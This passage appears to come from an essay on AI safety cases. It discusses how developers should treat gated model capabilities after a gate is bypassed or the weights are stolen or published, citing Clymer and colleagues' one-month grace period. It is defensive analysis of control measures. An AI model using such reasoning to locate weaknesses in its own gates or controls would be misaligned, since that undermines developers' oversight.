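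The case should also specify what happens after one of these events. Clymer and colleagues' one-month grace period is reasonable if the harm takes several months to carry out and the developer has tested that assumption. If the developer hasn't tested it, or if the weights have been stolen or published, it should assume that the affected people have the ungated capability. For a hosted model, the developer can then restrict their access until it has new evidence. It can't do this for stolen or published weights, so the case for those has to be based from the start on what the model can do without its gate.
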